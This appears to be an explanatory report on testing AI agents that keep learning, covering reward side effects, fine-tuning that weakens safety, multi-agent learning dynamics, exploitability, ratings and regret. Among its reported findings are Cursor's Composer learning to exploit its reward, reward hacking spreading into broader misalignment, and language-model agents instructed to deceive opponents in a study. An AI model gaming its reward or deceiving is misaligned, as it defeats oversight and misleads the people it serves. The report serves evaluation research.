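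#### The goblins

A harmless case from ChatGPT shows how the effects of a narrow reward can spread. Users noticed that it kept bringing up goblins, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The source was an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, because the reward meant to encourage a playful style had also favoured metaphors with creatures in them.

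OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also reused model outputs as training examples for later models, which could reinforce the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

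The goblin habit was harmless, and it arose over a series of releases, not through live learning. But a harmful habit, such as flattering users or skipping a safety check, could spread from one reward to general behaviour in the same way, and it would be harder to detect than an odd noun.

### Different changes call for different ways of learning

Changing the weights is only one way for a model to adapt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods across four patterns of change, mainly on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions, some changed its weights, and some compressed information into small add-on components or temporary updates. The study measured capability, not safety.

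GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, was tested on three unrelated subjects in sequence (tool use, then finance, then biology). It improved finance accuracy by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so forgetting can happen without weight updates. Self-distillation, in which each new version of the model learns partly from the previous one, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

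The ranking changed when models had to keep up with facts that were updated in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation damaged the model's knowledge of facts that had stayed the same, and its score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its answers, learned new facts without this loss. But GRPO did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the rewards were mostly noise. Self-distillation was among the best methods on that task.

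In the remaining test, agents carried out chains of tasks in an email application, where each step depended on the results of the previous one. Stored advice raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but success still fell towards zero as the chains approached ten steps.

A good result for a learning method therefore applies only to the kind of change tested. If self-distillation retained old skills when a model learned new ones, that result gives an evaluator no grounds to expect it to work as well when facts change.

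### From one round of training to continuous updates

Qi and colleagues, *RefusalGuard*, Alssum and colleagues and most of the work on emergent misalignment studied one-off fine-tuning. Their results show that an update can damage safety without anyone intending it, but give little evidence of how quickly damage would accumulate over hundreds of updates.

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, the first round of fine-tuning did most of the harm. Averaged over the six task orders, Llama's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23% after the first task, 30% after the second and 33.5% after the third. Mistral's average was highest after the second task. Multiplying the effect of a single fine-tuning by the number of updates would therefore probably overstate the total. Three rounds are too few to show where the rate would settle, and even if the average increase is small, the next task could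 still cause a large one.

Live training also uses a different signal. In most of these experiments, a model learned to imitate answers supplied by someone else. Cursor's Composer learns from its own answers and users' reactions to them, and Jackson and colleagues try to ensure that the data comes from the version currently in training. The Wikipedia results suggest that this kind of learning may disturb old knowledge less. The share-price results are a reason to be wary of noisy rewards, and Jackson and colleagues say their own signal is noisy enough to require large batches.

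Another risk is that a model that learns to exploit a flawed reward may become misaligned more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment in which this happened even though the training data contained nothing harmful. Composer did learn to exploit its reward, but Cursor describes no wider change in behaviour. The company's published improvements are in how long edits survive, how often users are dissatisfied and how fast the model responds. Composer's refusal rate could have risen or fallen without affecting any of these measures.

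## Why do agents that learn from each other undermine a single measurement?

When one agent in a population learns, it changes the environment of the others. Researchers study this problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward.

### Markov games

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.

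A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends this model to several agents. Wong, Bäck and colleagues trace it to work by Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994 in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It has a set of agents, a set of states $S$ and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$. All the agents act at once, and their choices form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after joint action $a$, and a reward function $R_i(s, a)$ gives agent $i$'s reward. Each agent has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, the probability that it chooses action $a_i$ in state $s$.

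Agent $i$ controls only its own part of the joint action. Write $a_{-i}$ for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. From agent $i$'s point of view, the chance that an action leads to $s'$ is

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

and its expected reward is

$$\bar R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

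Both are averages over what the other agents might do. When the other agents learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes and so do both averages, even though the rules of the game, $T$ and $R_i$, stay the same.

Suppose Ana's assistant negotiates her rent with the landlord's software, which is ready to yield in 70% of negotiations (all numbers here are made up). A counter-offer always succeeds in those negotiations and succeeds in 10% of the rest, so it works 73% of the time overall. If the software then learns that Ana usually accepts in the end, and yields in only 20% of negotiations, the success rate falls to 28%, even if the assistant has not changed.

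Methods designed for a single learner lose their guarantees when other agents are learning too. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each state. In a stationary environment, under suitable settings, these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. But when other agents are learning, the correct values keep changing. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that the best policy becomes a best response to the other agents' policies, so it changes when they do. If the others follow fixed policies, even random ones, the usual guarantees still hold. Q-learning may also work well when the others are learning, but there is no longer a proof that it will.

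### Two learners playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Let player 1 choose heads with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and player 2 with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. The choices match with probability $\tfrac12 + 2xy$, so player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$ points per round and player 2's is $-4xy$.

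The game has one Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. At this equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, so $x = y = 0$.

Now let both players learn by gradient ascent. After each round, each player moves its probability in the direction that would increase its own payoff, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope is $4y$ for player 1 and $-4x$ for player 2. With a step size of 0.05,

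$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.2\,x_t.$$

Player 1 starts with a slight preference for heads ($x = 0.1$) and player 2 with none ($y = 0$).

| Step | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses heads | Player 1's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 0.000 |
| 4 | 57.6% | 42.3% | −0.023 |
| 8 | 49.9% | 38.3% | 0.000 |
| 12 | 40.9% | 41.2% | +0.032 |
| 16 | 36.3% | 50.2% | −0.001 |
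| 20 | 39.8% | 60.7% | −0.044 |

Player 1 favours heads, so player 2 moves towards tails and does better. Player 1 then also moves towards tails and begins to match again, which pushes player 2 back towards heads.

A snapshot evaluation at step 4 would show player 1 losing, and one at step 12 would show it winning. These payoffs are exact, so playing more rounds with the frozen players would not change either result. Both players use the same rule with the same step size, so neither is better, and the lead switches between them about every eight steps.

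Freezing only one player would give a different wrong answer. If player 2 stayed as it was at step 4, player 1 would learn to choose tails every time and would win 0.15 points a round. Against a player 2 that keeps learning, player 1 never wins more than 0.06 points a round in the first 32 steps, about one full cycle.

Averages over that cycle don't show how much the players' behaviour varies. Player 1 chooses heads 50.1% of the time and player 2 51.4%, and player 1's average payoff is +0.004, but player 1's probability of choosing heads ranges from 36% to 68%.

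The swings also grow. The distance from equilibrium increases by 2% at each step, and by step 86 player 2 chooses heads every time. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) gives a geometric explanation. If the players adjusted continuously, they would move in a circle around the equilibrium. A step of finite size follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside. If the players take turns to adjust instead of moving simultaneously, they keep cycling but the swings stay bounded. The timing of the adjustments can therefore determine whether performance becomes more erratic, and neither player's own test would reveal that timing.

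### Cycles and chaos

Other learning methods besides gradient ascent also cycle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a broad family of methods in which each player favours the actions that have done best so far, with a penalty that discourages it from committing to one too quickly. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, suppose that players learn continuously and that the game has an equilibrium that uses every action. Then, from almost every starting position, play returns arbitrarily close to that position infinitely often. If two tests agree, the players may therefore have changed their behaviour and returned to it between the tests.

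Play can be less regular than this. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. When a tie was worth nothing, the players' strategies followed regular orbits. When a tie gave one player 0.25 points at the other's expense, three of the five starting positions with detailed measurements led to chaos, meaning that tiny differences in the starting position grew exponentially. At 0.5 points, four of the five did. Regular and chaotic orbits lay so close together that nobody could predict which kind an arbitrary starting position would produce.

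Each player's average payoff over time equalled the equilibrium payoff, though the payoff at any given step could differ considerably from it. Sato and colleagues also give a reason to expect capable learners to play irregularly. If one player followed a regular pattern, an opponent that could extrapolate it would exploit it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic.

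Later work found chaos in even simpler games. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved that matching pennies is chaotic when both players use multiplicative weights. This standard method makes an action exponentially more likely as its accumulated payoff grows. The chaos is in the players' running totals of what heads and tails would have earned, which determine their next choices. It persists if the players learn at different speeds or gradually slow down.

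Adding players makes stable behaviour rarer, at least in games with random payoffs. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) combined simulations with an approximate calculation for games with many possible actions. As the number of players increased, the range of conditions under which learning reliably settled at one point shrank towards zero. In one chaotic example with three players and 20 actions each, the probability of a given action varied over time by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. Players settled more easily when they discounted old experience quickly, because forgetting in this model pulls them towards choosing at random.

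Shared interests do not guarantee stability either. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) analysed large populations choosing between two resources, such as roads, that get worse as more agents use them. The agents began with different preferences and learned at different speeds. When one resource was worse than the other at the same level of use, fast enough learning always led to chaos. The average use of each resource over time still converged to its equilibrium value, although a single agent's average might not, and the population as a whole did worse than it would have at equilibrium.

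Average traffic can be right even when delays are too high. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's delay equals the share of traffic on their road. If traffic divides equally, every driver's delay is 0.5. If 80% of drivers take the first road one day and 20% the next, its average share is still 50%, but the average delay is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ on both days. An evaluator who checked only average traffic would miss the longer delay.

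Most of these results concern small games and learners that adjust by a simple rule after every round. Agents built on language models adapt less regularly, for example by writing a note after only some tasks, so the theorems don't establish that a market of such agents will cycle. But they do show that learning alone is no reason to expect the agents' behaviour to stabilise.

### When play does settle

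Convergence can mean that actual play approaches an equilibrium, or only that its average over time does. The average converges under much weaker conditions. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that if two players, each with two actions, use gradient ascent, their average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium even if their strategies cycle forever. The steps must be infinitesimal or shrink over time. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved that when players take turns updating their strategies, average play converges with a small constant step if the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium that uses every action.

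Calling this convergence can be misleading. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* points out that we don't say the moon converges to the earth because it orbits the earth. Cheung and Piliouras describe two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes. For safety, the extremes usually matter more than the average, because an assistant that shares too much one month can't undo the disclosure by sharing too little the next.

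Actual play settles under narrower conditions. In the continuous model of Mertikopoulos and colleagues, it can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. In the road games that Bielawski and colleagues describe, play reaches equilibrium if the agents learn slowly enough. Designers can also choose learning rules that converge. For example, "optimistic" methods use the previous step to anticipate the next one, which moves play toward equilibrium in games like matching pennies.

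These methods work less well when agents know little about each other. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied zero-sum games in which the players cannot communicate and each sees only its own rewards. They measured distance from equilibrium as the amount players could gain by switching to their best replies. After $T$ rounds, this gap can shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ for average play, but no faster than $T^{-1/4}$ if actual play must converge too. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many rounds for average play and at least sixteen times as many for actual play.

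Matching pennies helps explain the difference. If player 2 plays heads with probability $1/2 + y$, heads earns player 1 an average of $4y$ points more than tails. As player 2 improves and approaches an even mix, the two choices earn nearly the same, so player 1 learns less from each round.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that in some games, no deterministic rule for updating strategies can converge to equilibrium from every starting point if it also stays at equilibrium once it gets there. Their main example is an unusual game with a continuous loop of equilibria. In games whose equilibria are isolated points, convergent rules exist, but the one they construct first has to compute an equilibrium, which is probably impractical in large games. The theorem does not cover rules that involve chance. Players who jumped to random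 strategies would eventually come close to an equilibrium, but this could take exponentially long.

### Five ways to deal with other learners

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they handle changes in other agents, which they call opponents even when the agents cooperate. They illustrate the groups with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

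The simplest response is to *ignore* the problem and assume the other agents' behaviour is fixed. In fictitious play, an agent counts the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to those frequencies. If the opponent cooperates at random a quarter of the time, the agent correctly learns to defect. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's previous move, constant defection is no longer the best policy in a long game.

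An agent can also *forget*, by giving recent observations more weight than old ones. Most of the game-playing algorithms in this group assume that other agents change slowly, so that the recent past is a good guide to the next round, but some are built for abrupt changes. WoLF-PHC, a well-known example in the group, adjusts how fast it learns so that two copies can settle into stable behaviour, but this isn't guaranteed against a different kind of learner.

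Algorithms that *respond to target opponents* assume that their opponents belong to a known class. Minimax-Q assumes an opponent that always tries to minimise the agent's reward. Other algorithms assume that the opponent switches at random among a known list of strategies, such as tit-for-tat. These can handle sudden switches within the list but adapt poorly to a strategy outside it.

If the agent has no such list, it can *learn opponent models* from what it observes. Algorithms that do this typically assume that the opponent follows a fixed strategy and only infrequently changes to another. The agent has to detect each change and build a new model, or recall an old one if the opponent returns to an earlier strategy. Ana's assistant would be building a crude model of this kind if it kept notes on how the landlord's software negotiates. These methods do not account for an opponent that is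 reasoning about the agent.

The most elaborate response is *theory of mind*, in which the agent assumes that the others are modelling it too. The agent starts with some basic strategies it might be expected to use (level 0), works out the opponent's best reply to them (level 1), and then finds its own best reply to a mixture of both (level 2). Someone has to specify the basic strategies in advance, and the calculation can take a lot of computation.

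More reasoning does not necessarily stop the cycling. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), groups of people played a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewarded thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into stable cycles, apparently because people were reasoning about one another's reasoning.

In a test against opponents that never change, an agent that ignores change may do as well as one that handles it expertly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify opponents' adaptation as absent, slow or abrupt, and a test report could state which of these the agent faced. Good results against slow adaptation are weak evidence of how the agent will handle abrupt changes.

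### Learning during an interaction and between interactions

The consequences for testing depend on whether the agents start each interaction, such as a negotiation, afresh or carry over what they learned in earlier ones.

The two learners in matching pennies can illustrate both cases if their play is divided into matches of eight rounds. If both players return to their starting policies after each match, player 1 loses an average of 0.015 points per round in every match, and a tester can confirm this by repeating the match. If the players keep what they have learned, player 1 loses 0.015 per round in the first match, wins 0.020 in the second and loses 0.028 in the third, so a tester can infer little about the later matches from the first.

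When agents learn only during an interaction, a tester can repeat the interaction many times with fresh copies of the agents. Each run has to last as long as the interactions users will have, and the other side has to adapt as it would in real use. The tester should also report results turn by turn, since an average over the whole run could hide a late failure.

When learning carries over, a test result describes a particular set of agents at a particular point in their shared history. Testers need to save the state of every relevant agent, not only the one they are evaluating, and test at several points in that history. They also need several separate histories, because rounds within one history are not independent. If ten agents learn from one another for a month, the month is in many respects a single observation of the group, however many messages they exchange.

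Many real agents adapt both during an interaction and from one interaction to the next. Ana's assistant adapts to the landlord's software during a negotiation, and may save a note for next year's. Meanwhile, the landlord's software may learn from hundreds of other tenants. A test that gave the assistant a fresh copy of the software each time could measure the assistant's skill within one negotiation quite accurately, but would miss everything the software had learned since the previous negotiation.

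## Against which opponents and partners should a learning agent be tested?

Testing how Ana's assistant negotiates requires an opponent. This could be landlord software that the assistant has never negotiated with, software trained to beat it, or software that learns during the test. The assistant may do well against one and badly against another, so its score means little unless the tester reports which opponent was used.

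### Partners the agent has never met

Agents that learn together adjust to each other's habits. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this as a severe problem for agents that learn independently, because what they learn may not work with other agents. A good score with familiar partners is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well with new ones.

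Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, measures how well agents perform with unfamiliar partners and opponents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with more than 50 simulated environments and over 250 test scenarios. Researchers can train their agents in an environment as much as they like. In the test, some of the players are bots that the agents have never encountered, and the score is the average reward of the agents under test.

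A scenario mainly shows whether the tested agents' cooperation survives a few outsiders when they are in the majority, and can show whether they fit in with local customs when they are in the minority. In one scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. Berries ripen fastest when everyone plants the same colour, so the newcomers have to accept green. The standard learning algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tried did little better than random play in several groups of environments, including one about cooking together.

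The main score covers only the tested agents, so it could be high even if they harmed the bots. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the bots' rewards, which would show whether the tested agents had gained at the bots' expense.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite that tests agents alongside bots with fixed policies. The bots can react during a game. For example, one cleans only when other players are cleaning. But neither the bots nor the tested agents learn during a test, so the suite measures how an agent handles a first meeting. A tester could repeat the same scenarios as a learning agent gains experience. Because the bots stay the same, any lasting change in the score would come from the agent. The scores would still not show what happens when the bots learn from the agent too.

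### Opponents trained to beat the agent

Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against the worst opponent it could face. In the matching pennies example, player 1 began by choosing heads 60% of the time. It lost nothing on average, because player 2 chose heads and tails equally often. But an opponent that always chose tails would have won an average of 0.2 points a round from it.

Computing an agent's exploitability exactly requires working through every possible course of a game, which is impractical for large games. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues instead train an opponent against the agent and measure how well the opponent does. An opponent trained this way learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for games such as chess and Go.

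A trained opponent gives only a lower limit on exploitability, since a better one might win more. Melting Pot shows how far that limit can fall below the true value. To estimate the best possible score in each scenario, Agapiou and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly against the test bots. In 16 scenarios, the exploiter did no better than an agent that moved at random. They tried a different learning algorithm in five of the 16, and it did well. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the bots in those five scenarios could not be exploited.

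Nobody may have a reason to build the worst possible opponent. A landlord benefits from software that negotiates a higher rent, but not from software that makes Ana miss a dental appointment. An opponent trained to maximise its own payoff will therefore find different failures from one trained to cause harm, and a safety tester needs both. Exploitability also measures the agent only as it is at the time of the test. A learning agent might correct a weakness after a few losses, or learn a new one from its opponent.

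One exploiter may find only one weakness. The 2017 paper on independent learners also introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for building a varied set of opponents. PSRO starts with a few strategies and works out how often to use each, for example by finding an equilibrium among them. It then trains a new strategy to do well against that mixture, adds it to the set and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with only rock, it adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium then uses each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it. In the paper's coordination games, agents trained with PSRO depended much less on their training partners.

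These opponents are good at beating one another, but they may not resemble the partners an agent meets after deployment. A set built this way might contain no careless, confused or generous negotiators. Each strategy also stops changing once it joins the set.

### How ratings mislead

With many opponents, it is tempting to reduce the results to one number per agent. The Elo system, which comes from chess, does this. If agents $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted chance that $i$ wins is

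$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here every agent wins half its games, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time.

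Adding an exact copy of C raises B's average score from 50% to 63%, because B usually beats both copies and usually loses only to A. A's average falls to 37% because it now usually loses to two opponents. These scores change even though no agent has changed. If every pair plays equally often, B's Elo rating ends up 144 points above A's, which implies a 70% chance that B beats A, although B actually does so only 10% of the time.

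Cycles like this occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. Elo gave one AlphaGo version a 59% chance of beating the other, but that version had won only 30% of their games. An extension called multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent extra numbers to represent cyclic strengths, picked the likely winner in all three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that multidimensional Elo does not solve the problem of copies.

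#### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies on agents' ratings. In this method, two hypothetical players each choose a mixture of agents to represent them. The payoff is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is about +2.2 for a 90% chance, 0 for 50% and −2.2 for 10%. At equilibrium, both players choose a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average. An agent's rating is its average payoff against that mixture.

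In the original cycle, the mixture is one third of each agent, and all three have a rating of zero. When C has a copy, the two copies share C's third. B's rating is then

$$\tfrac13(-2.2) + \tfrac16(2.2) + \tfrac16(2.2) = 0,$$

the same as before. Any other division of C's third between the copies would also be an equilibrium, so the method picks the most even mixture, which is unique.

This has several drawbacks. The equilibrium may give weight to only a few tasks or opponents, so most of the data may not affect the ratings. Users can't give more weight to a task they consider important. Tiny changes in the results can also cause large jumps in the ratings. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents are tied until the first gains a slight extra advantage. The second agent's rating then drops from 0 to −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning. *Deviation Ratings*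 (2025) reports that later versions of the method do not always ignore copies when there are more than two players and their interests are not strictly opposed.

Ignoring copies can be a mistake in safety testing. If a thousand landlords use the same negotiating software, Ana is much more likely to meet it than a program with one user, yet Nash averaging would treat the thousand copies as one. This is reasonable for ranking agents when the choice of opponents is arbitrary, but a forecast of failures in use should weight each partner by how often users will meet it. In either case, a table showing the results of each pairing is more informative than a rating.

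### How would the opponents have reacted?

Ratings compare an agent with other agents, while regret compares its payoff with what it could have earned by playing differently. Regret is difficult to measure because the evaluator must decide what the opponents would have done if the agent had played differently.

Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the agent's payoff in round $t$. It depends on all the agent's actions so far, because opponents may react to them. External regret assumes that the opponents would have done exactly what they did:

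$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

Policy regret assumes that the agent would have played $a$ from the start, and that the opponents would have reacted:

$$R_{\text{pol}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a,\dots,a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

These can differ widely in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. An agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move.

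| Agent's play | Points earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Constant defection against tit-for-tat scores perfectly on external regret, because defecting was the best reply to an opponent that defected in 99 rounds. But tit-for-tat defected only because the agent had. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the agent's score with the 300 points it would have earned by cooperating throughout. External regret penalises an agent that always cooperates for not earning 500 points, which it could have earned only if tit-for-tat had kept cooperating while the agent defected.

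*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) notes that an algorithm can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. For example, it could keep choosing an action that makes its opponent punish every next move equally. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) points out that two players who both minimise external regret end up defecting. With the payoffs used in that paper, each earns 0.2 a round, whereas two tit-for-tat players would earn 0.6 each.

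Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret either. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) construct a case in which any play that does well by one measure must do badly by the other. They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use certain stable learning algorithms with low external regret. That could justify using external regret, the simpler measure, for some markets. But Liu and colleagues object that this result requires opponents that react little to recent moves, which excludes tit-for-tat.

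Policy regret also applies to hostile opponents. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that minimising policy regret amounts to finding an equilibrium strategy when the opponent in a zero-sum game always makes the most damaging reply to the agent's current policy.

#### Why policy regret is hard to estimate

A record of past interactions contains only the opponents' reactions to what the agent did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent, because an opponent could punish the agent forever for its first move, and the agent would find out too late to do anything about it.

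The problem is easier if opponents soon forget. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents that react only to the agent's last $m$ policies, always by the same rule. Once the agent has kept one policy for $m$ episodes in a row, the opponent's reaction settles, and a tester can measure it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari similarly have the agent repeat each action for longer than the opponent's memory lasts. This repetition slows learning. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, the guaranteed limit on regret after $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds.

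A short memory may not be enough if the benchmark is a strategy that can react rather than one repeated action, because a player that remembers only the last round can still carry information forward by encoding it in its own moves. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially. This assumption seems doubtful for agents with persistent memory, because a note that Ana accepted the first offer could affect every later negotiation.

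Unlike economists who study people, software testers who have saved copies of all the agents can restore them and run the same month again with a different policy. This gives the regret relative to that one alternative. They can't try every alternative, and they rarely have copies of other companies' agents.

### Three tests with language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to agents that improve by rewriting text or code. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, August 2026) introduced OASE, a method that tests agents against past opponents to decide which changes they should keep. Each agent has a written list of strategies, and a language model proposes four revised lists after every round of play. OASE compares each revision with the current list in 64 pairs of simulated games, using the same past opponents and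 random events for both games in a pair. The agent adopts a revision only if it earns at least 0.005 more on average than the current list.

Groups of four agents played for 15 rounds of revision in each of 20 runs. In one game, an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, the equilibrium is to bid 75% of what the item is worth to the bidder. The agents' final distance from equilibrium was 0.057 with OASE and 0.133 with a baseline that revised strategies without such tests. In a game where firms choose how much to produce, the distance was 0.065 with OASE and 0.077 with the baseline. In the auction, the better replies found by a limited search gained 0.010 against the OASE agents and 0.049 against the baseline agents.

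Pairing the tests halved the variance of the estimated improvement, so a tester would need about half as many games for the same precision. It is less clear that the tests made the agents better learners. Together, OASE agents adopted 0.78 revisions per round, compared with 3.98 for the baseline, and in the auction they mainly avoided moving further from equilibrium. A group that never changed might have done the same. Zhang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to run OASE without its acceptance rule to find out. The past opponents were also incomplete copies, which had their old strategies but a neutral memory instead of their own.

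#### Populations that change in composition

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked which types of agent would spread in a population. Agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play for them, and each program could read its opponent's code. The researchers instructed some agents to maximise their payoff without deception, some to deceive where that helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. Pairs of agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, in ten separate runs.

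The study then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation,

$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\big],$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population and $A$ is the table of payoffs between types. A type's share grows when it earns more than the population average. In a game about collecting coins, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mixture. A test among mostly cooperative agents would therefore be a poor guide to what happens when most agents are deceptive.

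The equation lets each type's share change but keeps the payoffs fixed, and it can't add a fourth type. But the agents kept changing. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and relied more on the history of play afterwards, so testing even a single pair could give different results in round one and round ten.

#### Opponents that improve with the agent

In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (June 2026), Li, Ge and colleagues had language models rewrite programs that play a three-a-side maritime game of capture the flag. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the set of opponents that later programs play against. It also gives extra weight to the opponent the champion does worst against, and checks promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three. Two other systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, kept the same opponents throughout.

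After 400 iterations with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ShinkaEvolve's programs won 78.0% of games against the opponents used in development, and FAMOU's won 74.3%. Against five new opponents, FAMOU's programs won 61.7% and ShinkaEvolve's won 34.2%. A tester who had used only the familiar opponents would have wrongly ranked ShinkaEvolve higher. OpenEvolve's programs scored lower than ShinkaEvolve's on the full benchmark but beat them in direct matches, which is another reason not to rely on a single rating.

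In preliminary experiments, scores from three games per opponent were almost useless for predicting scores from 20 to 40 games, with a rank correlation of only 0.11. FAMOU's combined score for wins and winning margin fell from 0.521 to 0.385 when Li and colleagues removed the longer checks, and to 0.450 when they instead removed the growing set of opponents. Each comparison was a single run, and FAMOU also used more computing than its rivals. The study therefore gives good evidence that fixed opponents can mislead, but only weak evidence about how much a growing set helps.

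### A protocol for learning agents

A tester can test the agent first with frozen partners, then with partners that adapt, and finally with partners trained to exploit it. The tester would save the full state of Ana's assistant at release, after one month and after three months, and run all three tests on each saved copy.

Frozen partners, whose behaviour is fixed, show whether the agent itself has changed. Every saved copy of the agent should face the same partners, including some that nobody used in development, under the same random events. The tester should restore the copy to its saved state after each interaction so that it doesn't learn from the test. Each copy should also play enough games to give a precise win rate. If an agent wins half its games against a partner, the standard error after 20 games is 11 percentage points.

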